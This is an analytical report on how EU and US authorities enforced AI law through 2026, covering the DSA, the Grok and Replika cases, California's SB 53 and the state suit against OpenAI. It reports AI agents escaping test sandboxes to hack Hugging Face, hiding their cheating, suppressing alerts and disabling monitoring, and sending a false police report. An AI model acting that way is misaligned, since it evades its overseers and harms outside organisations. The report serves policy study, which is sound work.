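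The other complaint is that the EU censors Americans through the Digital Services Act (DSA). The act requires online platforms to deal with illegal content, and the largest ones must also reduce broader risks, including risks to public debate. If a platform applies one set of rules worldwide to satisfy EU regulators, it may remove Americans' posts that are legal in the United States.

Critics can point to a letter that Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner, sent Elon Musk in August 2024, shortly before Musk interviewed Trump on the social network X. In it, Breton reminded Musk of X's duties under the DSA. It looked like an official using a safety law to influence an election interview in another country. The Commission said Breton's colleagues hadn't approved the letter, and Breton left office the next month.

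On 23 December 2025 the State Department barred Breton and four European campaigners from entering the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. One of the four was Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The Commission condemned the bans and said it applies the same rules to every company that does business in Europe.

The dates show American officials reacting to European decisions more clearly than they show the reverse.

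| Period | Decision in Brussels | Response or demand from Washington |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Fines Google €2.95 billion over online advertising (5th) | Trump threatens a trade investigation (5th) |
| November 2025 | Proposes the digital omnibus (19th) | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick links lower steel tariffs to changes in digital rules (24th) |
| December 2025 | Fines X €120 million (5th) | Trade officials threaten European service companies (16th); visa bans (23rd) |
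| July 2026 | Fines Google €890 million over search and its app store (23rd) | Trump announces an investigation and predicts a tariff (24th) |

The clearest sign of American influence is a short delay before the first of these fines. Trump threatened tariffs over digital rules in late August 2025. On 1 September, Reuters reported that the Commission had held back its fine on Google after its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected because of trade. The evidence of influence therefore does not rest on timing alone. But the Commission imposed the fine four days later, which suggests that his objection achieved little.

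Timing is the only public evidence for most other claims of influence. Lutnick made the demand about steel after the Commission had proposed the omnibus, so that demand can't have caused the proposal, though earlier ones might have. The Commission also kept acting against American companies after each round of threats. It opened an investigation of Musk's chatbot Grok about five weeks after the visa bans, and sent its first AI Act requests a month after Trump announced the trade investigation. On 3 December 2026 it accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

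### X and Grok

The Commission has opened two cases against X, an American company. It opened the first in December 2023 and fined X €120 million two years later, after finding that X had misled users by selling "verified" badges without checking identities, kept an inadequate archive of advertisements, and blocked researchers from public data. None of these breaches depended on what users may say, which weakens the claim that the fine was censorship. The censorship objection is stronger for the Commission's continuing investigation into how X handles illegal content.

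In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to comply, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). Trump announced the trade investigation nine days later. The approval suggests that the Commission was not seeking a fight with Musk, but it doesn't show whether the Commission wanted a quiet settlement or was simply satisfied with the plan.

The Grok case began on 26 January 2026, after X users had asked the chatbot to undress people in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexual images of children. X had filed three annual risk reports under the DSA without assessing Grok, and in one of them it had rated the spread of such material a "low risk item".

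More than ten months later, the Commission had reached no decision. Vergnolle argues that if the Commission can't enforce the law against such plainly illegal material, it will struggle with more disputed harms such as disinformation. This pace isn't unusual for the DSA. The Commission took nearly two years to reach preliminary findings on the addictive design of TikTok, which has a Chinese owner, and more than two and a half years for those on scam advertisements on Meta's platforms. Its first preliminary findings against X took about seven months.

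The DSA was also the most obvious tool for the Commission in January 2026, because the Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act against developers. The new ban on "nudification" systems did not start until 2 December.

### Italy's cases against Replika and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against chatbots before the Commission did. Its cases are a useful comparison because it has applied the same privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), to American and Chinese companies.

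Replika is an AI companion made by Luka, an American company. In February 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data. It cited risks to children and emotionally fragile users, and found that the app didn't check ages and gave minors unsuitable replies. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for processing data without a proper legal basis and for lacking age checks.

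On 28 January 2025, the Garante asked China's DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where the company stored them. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The Garante rejected that answer and, on 30 January, ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data and opened an investigation. It acted to protect privacy, as did the American states that banned DeepSeek from government devices.

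Opposition to China alone does not explain the record of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, which acted against the American chatbot Replika two years before it acted against China's DeepSeek. It also blocked OpenAI's ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023, until OpenAI made changes. The GDPR helps to explain why Italy could move first. A company with a European headquarters usually deals mainly with that country's regulator, which for many American companies is Ireland's. The companies behind all three chatbots had no European base at the time, so any national regulator could act against them.

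These orders did little about catastrophic risk. They did not require the companies to test whether a model could help build a weapon or escape human control.

### Restraint, hostility or whichever law is ready?

People who think Europe goes easy on American companies have some evidence. The trade commissioner reportedly delayed a fine, the Grok case is still open, and the AI Office had sent only requests four months after it gained its powers. The trade group Digital SME Alliance told Soares that Europe's response to the Hugging Face hack had been "silence". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation, wanted the AI Office to act early and focus on the few companies with the most capable models. She also warned that the lack of a visible "warning shot" was no reason to ignore biological risks and loss of control.

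Europe also depends on the companies it regulates. When a US Commerce Department order in June 2026 cut European users off from two Anthropic models, the Commission said such measures shouldn't discriminate against partners, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Anthropic had separately offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model. Officials who need a developer's goodwill and Washington's permission to use the best models have a reason to avoid disputes, even without a tariff threat.

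But the Commission has kept fining large American companies after being threatened, and its possible investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic would provoke Washington again. A shortage of staff and doubts about the testing exemption explain the slow start to enforcing the AI Act at least as well as fear of Trump does.

Trump's opposite complaint, that Europe targets American companies, rests mainly on who pays the fines. The fines alone are weak evidence of targeting, because American companies run most of the largest platforms and build most of the leading models. The Commission has also used the DSA against Chinese-owned services, including TikTok, AliExpress and Temu. When it accused TikTok of addictive design in February 2026, Virkkunen said that "we enforce our legislation to protect our children and our citizens online" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a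 Systemic Risk*). American attorneys general make the same appeal to child protection.

The suspicion has some basis. Virkkunen's job includes "tech sovereignty", and she responded to the June order by calling for less dependence on foreign technology. In September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for "pacing" frontier models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Europe has few such models of its own, so it would give up less than the United States if everyone slowed down. Still, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other organisations' systems, and American officials are investigating too. Bot Mutiny, citing Axios, reports that the Federal Trade Commission sent both companies demands for documents on 14 October.

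Mistral, a French company, would make a better test. But Virkkunen didn't disclose which developers received the August questions about security, so outsiders can't check whether the AI Office asked Mistral the same questions it asked American companies.

The third explanation, that European officials use whichever law is ready, best explains which cases they bring. Italy used privacy law in 2023, the Commission used the DSA against Grok in January 2026, and the AI Office started sending requests within weeks of gaining its powers. It is weaker at explaining how fast a case moves or how large a fine is, where officials have more discretion. Politicians also decide when a law is ready, as they did when they postponed the high-risk rules.

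European commissioners decide collectively, so the one who negotiates tariffs with Washington could argue for delaying a large fine on OpenAI. The public might learn of this only through a leak.

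## Has anyone enforced the law against catastrophic AI risk?

By early December 2026, no AI company had paid a fine or received a court order over catastrophic risk. The European Commission has been able to impose fines over such risk only since August 2026, and California's attorney general has had a similar power since January 2026 under SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. California came closest on 16 November, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, but the suit relies mainly on much older laws.

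### The bill Newsom vetoed

California's legislators had first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, written by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to assess whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure. They would also have had to hire outside auditors every year and keep a "kill switch", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Developers would have had to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if the harm had not yet happened.

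In 2024, eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom about a state bill, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical". According to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025), 165 companies and organisations also registered opposition. Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

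Small models can be dangerous, but that objection doesn't explain why Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, since that bill also covers only the largest models. The two bills differ much more in what they require of developers than in which developers they cover.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as one in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and officials check their claims. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better laws later, because legislating early may entrench rules that don't work and waiting may leave people exposed.

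Legislators removed many of the bill's checks on companies shortly before passing it. San Francisco Public Press reports that they dropped outside audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and limited whistleblower protection to employees in critical safety roles. An earlier draft required companies to report the theft of a model if it could lead to safety risks, but an amendment of 5 September 2025 required a report only if the theft caused injury or death. Wiener's spokesperson said the changes came from talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics, but his staff couldn't say who had asked for which edit. The same amendment also tightened the bill by lowering the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50.

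### What SB 53 requires

The law applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. When Newsom signed the law, San Francisco Public Press counted five of them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

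SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident is only part of its definition of catastrophic risk. According to the full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
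- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident as catastrophic, so separate deaths are not added together. If 60 teenagers killed themselves over several years after a chatbot encouraged them to, the law would not treat those deaths as a catastrophic risk.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it then does, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risk that a model will get around oversight inside the company. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these practices. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally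 every three months.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

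Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which depends on severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. San Francisco Public Press calculates that the maximum comes to $20,000 per life if an incident kills 50 people. That comparison is a little unfair, because the fine is for breaking disclosure duties or the company's own framework, and victims can still sue for their losses under other laws. But the penalty is small for companies this large, and SB 53 doesn't itself provide for a court order to stop a dangerous test.

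The public will see little of what companies report. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the emergency office will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in January 2027. An insider could tell the attorney general more, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises SB 53 for protecting only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

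### Why the Hugging Face hack fell below the threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Snow's conclusion mostly follows from the law's definitions of the four kinds of critical safety incident.

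| Kind of incident | What the hack involved | What SB 53 also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), or their alteration or theft | A break-in at another company; no reported theft of OpenAI's weights | Death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | A cyberattack by models that had evaded their developer's control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
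| Loss of control of a frontier model | Loss of control | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception by a model to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring | Attempts by the agents to hide their cheating | Materially increased catastrophic risk, shown outside an evaluation designed to elicit the deception |

The hack was the kind of event lawmakers had worried about, but nobody reported a death, an injury or a billion-dollar loss. Deception is the only one of the law's criteria that could still apply, and Snow's conclusion is easiest to dispute on that point.

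SB 53 arguably doesn't exclude the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, though KQED reads the law as expressly excluding it. The exclusion covers only an evaluation designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. If the models also deceived OpenAI, that was a side effect.

The state would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Officials could argue that models demonstrate such a risk when they hide their conduct while attacking a real company. OpenAI could reply that the behaviour of experimental models in a hacking test is weak evidence about the risk of mass casualties. The research group METR did not publish its findings on the agents' behaviour until late August, after Snow had testified, so he may not have known how much the agents had concealed.

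A later incident may fit the definition better. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Those agents were doing ordinary work, so the exemption for evaluations would be harder to invoke. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI also reported the incident to the state, because those reports are confidential.

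The emergency office defended the threshold, telling Mission Local that legislators never meant AI companies to report all their cybersecurity problems to the state. Some limit makes sense because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and an office that received a report on every failed test might miss the serious ones. But a law meant to produce evidence about AI risk works poorly if it doesn't cover an AI system's attack on another company.

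### The Midas Project's complaints

SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow its own framework, and that duty applies even if nobody is harmed. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of violating that duty.

The first accusation came in February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project argued this rating should have triggered special safeguards against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages safety work. OpenAI said it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and its tests suggested that the model couldn't. It admitted that its framework's wording was "ambiguous"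 and that it had no definitive way to measure whether a model could work that independently.

A court could reasonably side with either party on that wording. OpenAI's good faith might protect it from a charge of making a misleading statement, but SB 53 has no similar exception for a company that fails to follow its own framework.

The second complaint, in September, is easier to check. In May, OpenAI had published a new Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI published no tiers for its next three major releases, GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing by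 reading the documents released with those models.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53. It had tested the models under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its work on the most serious risks. OpenAI's answer is fairly strong on cyberattacks, because it assessed GPT-6 Astra under that policy and published its highest rating for cyber risk. The answer is much weaker on loss of control, because the Midas Project says the older policy has no assessment for it.

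OpenAI would face at most $3 million in penalties if a court counted each release as one violation, or $12 million if it counted every missing category. A company can also avoid future violations by promising less, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low bar because a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it.

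Bonta has not announced a case on either complaint. In February his office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### Efforts to close the gap

On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wants the law to cover models during training and evaluation. It also wants developers to monitor these models for serious incidents, which it defines as conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

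That definition would cover the Hugging Face hack, but it could leave out an agent that escaped and used someone else's computers without touching confidential data. OpenAI separately wants stronger protection against models that get around a developer's own security.

The request may be sincere, but OpenAI would also benefit from the change. It had already disclosed its incident and taken the criticism, while rivals could legally stay silent about theirs. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their models soon afterwards, but no law required them to tell the public. If every company had to report incidents, none could gain an advantage by hiding them.

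Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the law's update process wouldn't fix this problem. Each year the state's technology department must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The law doesn't require it to review the definition of a critical safety incident, so legislators would have to revisit that themselves.

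On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. The order revives parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Newsom's term ends in January 2027. CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reports that neither the Democrat nor the Republican running to succeed him would commit to two requirements he called for that day. So California's policy on rogue AI may depend on who is governor, even when both parties' candidates take much the same position.

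Two of the eight members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that they didn't regret their opposition. Khanna said the federal government was better placed to regulate the training methods behind the hack. Many people who favour strong rules agree that national rules would be better, but Congress had passed none by the time of the hack.

### California's suit against OpenAI

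Bonta had opened a formal investigation into the hack by September. At the end of that month he served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He needed the company's records because outsiders had seen little. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had limited the research groups METR and Redwood Research to 18 days of activity, and that the groups had agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards worked.

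On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta filed a 31-page complaint in San Francisco. He accuses OpenAI of deceiving customers and the public by saying that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight. He alleges that in the weeks before the hack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, which Bonta cites as evidence of poor monitoring.

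Bonta's second claim is that OpenAI's way of testing models is a public nuisance. A public nuisance has to affect a community or a considerable number of people, but the hack directly harmed only one company. So he argues that unsafe tests endanger any computer connected to the internet, and cites similar attacks by OpenAI's agents that came to light after the hack, including some on foreign governments' health databases. OpenAI could answer that it has since strengthened its safeguards, so there is no remaining danger for a judge to correct.

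Courts have disagreed about how broadly nuisance law applies. A California appeals court used it in 2017 to hold paint companies responsible for lead paint in homes, while Oklahoma's supreme court refused in 2021 to apply it to an opioid maker. The California precedent helps Bonta somewhat, but no court has yet decided whether the risk from AI tests can be a nuisance.

Bonta is asking for civil penalties, an order that OpenAI change its practices, and the profits from the practices he calls risky. He called the hack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is a more careful description than Bonta's, which could suggest 80 attacks on outsiders.

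Bonta doesn't appear to be suing OpenAI under SB 53 itself. On the first page of the complaint, he cites only the unfair competition law and the civil code's nuisance provisions. But the unfair competition law covers "unlawful" business practices, including breaches of other statutes, so the state could still use it to rely on a breach of SB 53. Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, which would violate SB 53 if the policy in question was the company's published framework.

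He had practical reasons to choose the older laws. A judge in a nuisance case can order a company to change how it works, while SB 53 provides only for fines. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk and a company's compliance with its own framework, but the unfair competition law also covers other safety promises. The older laws are also less exposed to federal attempts to override state AI laws.

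OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and the objection has some merit. Anthropic and Meta are also based in California, and their models also got into other organisations' systems, but Bonta hasn't sued either company. The objection will get stronger if he never does.

There are reasons for the difference, though. OpenAI has admitted to many incidents, and a deception case depends on what each company promised. Bonta also knows OpenAI unusually well, because its 2025 restructuring as a for-profit company was tied to an agreement with his office. He says he is still monitoring the rest of the industry. Party politics also seems an unlikely reason for choosing OpenAI, because seven Republican attorneys general had sued it a month earlier, partly over rogue agents.

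If every lab has the same problem, that would be a reason for a rule that covers all of them, but it wouldn't excuse OpenAI's conduct.

### A request to Congress and a new law in New York

On 24 September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress, asking for rules that would make companies develop AI at an "intentional pace" and build in safety and transparency from the start. They warned that unchecked AI development could threaten the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security (Minnesota Attorney General, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026).

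The letter concerns how companies develop AI, while the attorneys general's earlier letters were about chatbots and children. Attorneys general from 26 states signed it, fewer than the 44 who signed the August 2025 letter on children but still more than half of the states. Members of both parties signed within ten days of President Trump calling the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

They were also defending their own powers when they asked Congress to leave state AI laws in place and give state attorneys general full authority to enforce any federal rules. But the request has merit, because a federal agency whose leaders answer to the president might not enforce those rules.

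New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators first passed was tougher than SB 53 in several ways. San Francisco Public Press reports that it required companies to report incidents that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm had followed. The bill also let officials read most of what companies blacked out of their safety plans, and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences.

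Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the act closer to California's. The maximum fine fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. But the shorter deadline helps only if the law requires the incident to be reported, and New York may have copied the gap in California's law that let the Hugging Face hack go unreported.

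### Why enforcement came late

Party politics explains little of the delay. A Democrat wrote SB 1047, eight Democrats in Congress opposed it and a Democratic governor vetoed it. SB 53 later passed the Assembly by 57 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8. Republicans elsewhere have asked courts for stricter limits on OpenAI's research than California's legislators ever passed.

Politics in a broader sense matters more. Technology companies lobbied against SB 1047 and took part in the talks that narrowed SB 53. Newsom also had reason to listen to them because the industry is so important to California's economy. Lobbying probably explains much of the narrow drafting, though some legislators may have thought the risks were too distant to justify heavier duties.

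The narrow drafting helps explain why OpenAI didn't have to report the hack and why Bonta relied on older laws, but not why he waited until November 2026. The deception and nuisance laws he used existed long before OpenAI did, and he could have sued under them at any time if he'd had the evidence.

The best explanation of the timing is that there was no earlier known incident. In February, The Midas Project gave California a detailed accusation that arguably fell under a new statute, but no public case followed. After an AI system hacked a company, 15 states told OpenAI within weeks to preserve its records, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*, and Bonta sued within four months.

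However, what officials know depends partly on what companies have to report. OpenAI had detected irregular activity by its agents in May, two months before the hack. Wiener, who was running for Congress when he spoke to Mission Local, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. He is probably right, since an incident didn't have to cause casualties to be covered. The bill might also have required OpenAI to report some of the earlier warning signs, in which case California could have started investigating before July.

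That is far from certain, because OpenAI would still have had to recognise the signs as serious, and Bonta alleges that it ignored or missed them. Annual audits might have caught what the company overlooked, but only if the auditors had examined how it contained its tests.

The Midas Project's September complaint is a useful test of the explanation because it concerns missing assessments of loss of control and involves no victim. If Bonta brings a case over them, he will show that an official can enforce a law on catastrophic risk without waiting for an incident.

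## Does attention to one risk take enforcement away from others?

Most state suits against AI companies centre on children, and only California has sued mainly over loss of control. Child-safety cases may have taken up time that officials would otherwise have given to catastrophic risk, or they may have made cases about catastrophic risk easier to bring. So far there is more evidence that they made such cases easier to bring, but nobody publishes the figures on staff time that would settle the question.

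### Crowding out and spillover

Crowding out means that attention to one risk reduces enforcement against another. If child safety crowds out catastrophic risk, we would expect an attorney general's budget to stay about the same while lawyers move from other work to chatbot cases. We would also expect a wave of suits about children to delay suits about unsafe testing. Complaints about children would probably omit claims about loss of control, or officials would drop those claims when they settle.

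Spillover means that attention to one risk increases the effort spent on another. If it occurs, a popular child-safety suit should help an office win a bigger budget, and the people it hires should also work on other AI cases. Offices that have sued over chatbots should act faster when an AI system escapes, and their complaints should cover both dangers.

Attention to one risk may also have little effect on enforcement against the other. If officials simply respond to incidents, they will bring one kind of case after a teenager's death and another kind after a hack.

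The share of effort spent on one risk can fall without another risk crowding it out. Suppose an office has ten lawyers, two of whom work on loss of control. After an outcry about chatbots, legislators pay for five more lawyers, all for children's cases. The share working on loss of control falls from 20 to 13 per cent, although nobody has stopped working on it. To detect crowding out, one would need to know how many lawyers worked on each risk before and after the outcry.

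Without those numbers, the evidence is indirect. California's plan to hire an AI expert and technologists suggests that attention to one risk could help enforcement against others, since the same people could examine a chatbot or a test environment. Success in court could either extend enforcement to other risks or concentrate it on one. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* traces the October plaintiffs' method to cases such as New Mexico's against Meta, which produced $375 million in penalties and another $567 million in relief. The plaintiffs then used that method against rogue agents as well. But an official choosing between a claim with that record and an untested claim about insecure testing has good reason to pick the proven one.

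Some people have moved from chatbot harms to catastrophic risk. Matthew Platkin led the December 2025 letter about chatbots from 42 attorneys general while he was New Jersey's attorney general. In November 2026 he was one of the lawyers who sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX for four non-profits, including the child-safety group Heat Initiative. The non-profits accuse the companies of knowingly building technology that poses catastrophic risks to humanity, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes AI agents trying to hack a university's digital library and sending a false report to Philadelphia's police. It relies on the same California statute that Attorney General Rob Bonta used four days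 later.

### Thirteen enforcement actions

The table below lists the most prominent American and European enforcement actions against AI developers from January 2025 to early December 2026. An action qualifies if a public body used a legal power to make a developer obey an existing law, or to check whether the developer had obeyed it, and the case concerned a chatbot or general-purpose model. This includes lawsuits, fines, orders, investigations and formal demands for information. Coordinated suits count as one action, as do several steps by the same officials over the same conduct.

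The rule excludes letters without legal force, congressional inquiries, private lawsuits, export restrictions and decisions about what governments buy. It also excludes the FTC's proposed statement on "woke AI", which isn't aimed at a particular company.

A case counts as involving catastrophic risk if officials raise loss of control or misuse on a mass scale, even if the incident behind it did limited damage.

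| Date | Action | Main harm | Officials | Legal tool | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Order against DeepSeek | Privacy | Italy's data protection authority | GDPR | Absent |
| 2025 | Fine on the maker of Replika | Privacy, lack of age checks | Italy's data protection authority | GDPR | Absent |
| September 2025 | Orders to seven chatbot companies | Harm to children | FTC (Republican-led) | Demand for information | Absent |
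| January 2026 | Kentucky's suit against Character.AI's owner | Harm to children | Republican | Consumer protection law | Absent |
| January 2026 | Investigation of Grok | Sexual images | European Commission | Digital Services Act | Absent |
| June 2026 | Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman | Harm to users, especially minors | Republican | Consumer protection, negligence, product liability, nuisance | Secondary, since September |
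| August 2026 | First AI Act requests to developers | Copyright, model security | European Commission | AI Act | Secondary |
| By October 2026 | 42-state investigation of OpenAI | Product safety, privacy | Both parties, led by New York (Democratic) | Joint state investigation | Absent |
| By October 2026 | Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents | Loss of control | European Commission | AI Act | Main |
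| October 2026 | Demands to OpenAI and Anthropic | Loss of control | FTC (Republican-led) | Demand for documents | Main |
| October 2026 | Eight states' suits against OpenAI | Harm to children and other users | Seven Republicans, one Democrat | Mainly consumer protection law | Secondary |
| November 2026 | California's suit against OpenAI | Loss of control | Democratic | Unfair competition law, nuisance | Main |
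| November 2026 | Oregon's suit against OpenAI | Harm to children | Democratic | Consumer protection law | Absent |

Catastrophic risk is the main claim in three of the 13 actions (23 per cent), a secondary claim in three (23 per cent) and absent from seven (54 per cent). These shares depend heavily on counting the eight October suits as one action. If each suit counted separately, there would be 20 actions, and catastrophic risk would be the main claim in 15 per cent, a secondary claim in 50 per cent and absent from 35 per cent.

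Several entries are judgement calls. *Eight States Sue OpenAI* says only that the 42-state investigation covers product safety and privacy, which could include how OpenAI tests its models. The entry for the FTC's October demands rests on press reports. For California's entry, "main" seems fair because Attorney General Bonta warns in the complaint that a future loss of control could endanger any product that depends on a computer or the internet. That choice is debatable, since California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) presents the suit as a response to "cybersecurity incidents", and the complaint dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI. Changing one entry would move a share by about eight percentage points.

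The order of the cases is more informative than the shares. Six of the actions began before the Hugging Face hack of July 2026, and none of those raised catastrophic risk at first. Six more began after the hack, and five of those raised catastrophic risk. These counts exclude the 42-state investigation, which was under way by October. Child-safety cases also continued, so officials seem to have added a new concern without abandoning the old one. However, the European Commission gained its AI Act powers in August, so it might have asked some of its questions even without the hack.

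The officials' party explains little here, since one of the two American actions mainly about loss of control came from a Republican-led FTC and the other from a Democratic attorney general.

Such a small sample can't show whether crowding out happened. The table omits any case that an office didn't bring because it lacked staff. Officials keep many investigations secret, and journalists are more likely to report on famous companies. The table also counts a request for documents the same as a lawsuit that could occupy an office for years. Most of the later cases respond to the same hack and what officials learned after it, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

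### Do warnings about catastrophe distract the public?

Many critics argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. A control group read no headlines. Everyone else read five, with short introductions, about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results.

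Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the average ratings. The researchers first tested capability in February, and likelihood and impact in May. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests.

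| Rating | First test | June repeat |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If existential warnings distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen, but three of the four measures rose or stayed about the same in both tests. The only sign of distraction was a drop of 0.42 points in the fourth measure in May, about 5 per cent of the scale's range. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance (adjusted P = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger June experiment. In June, every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

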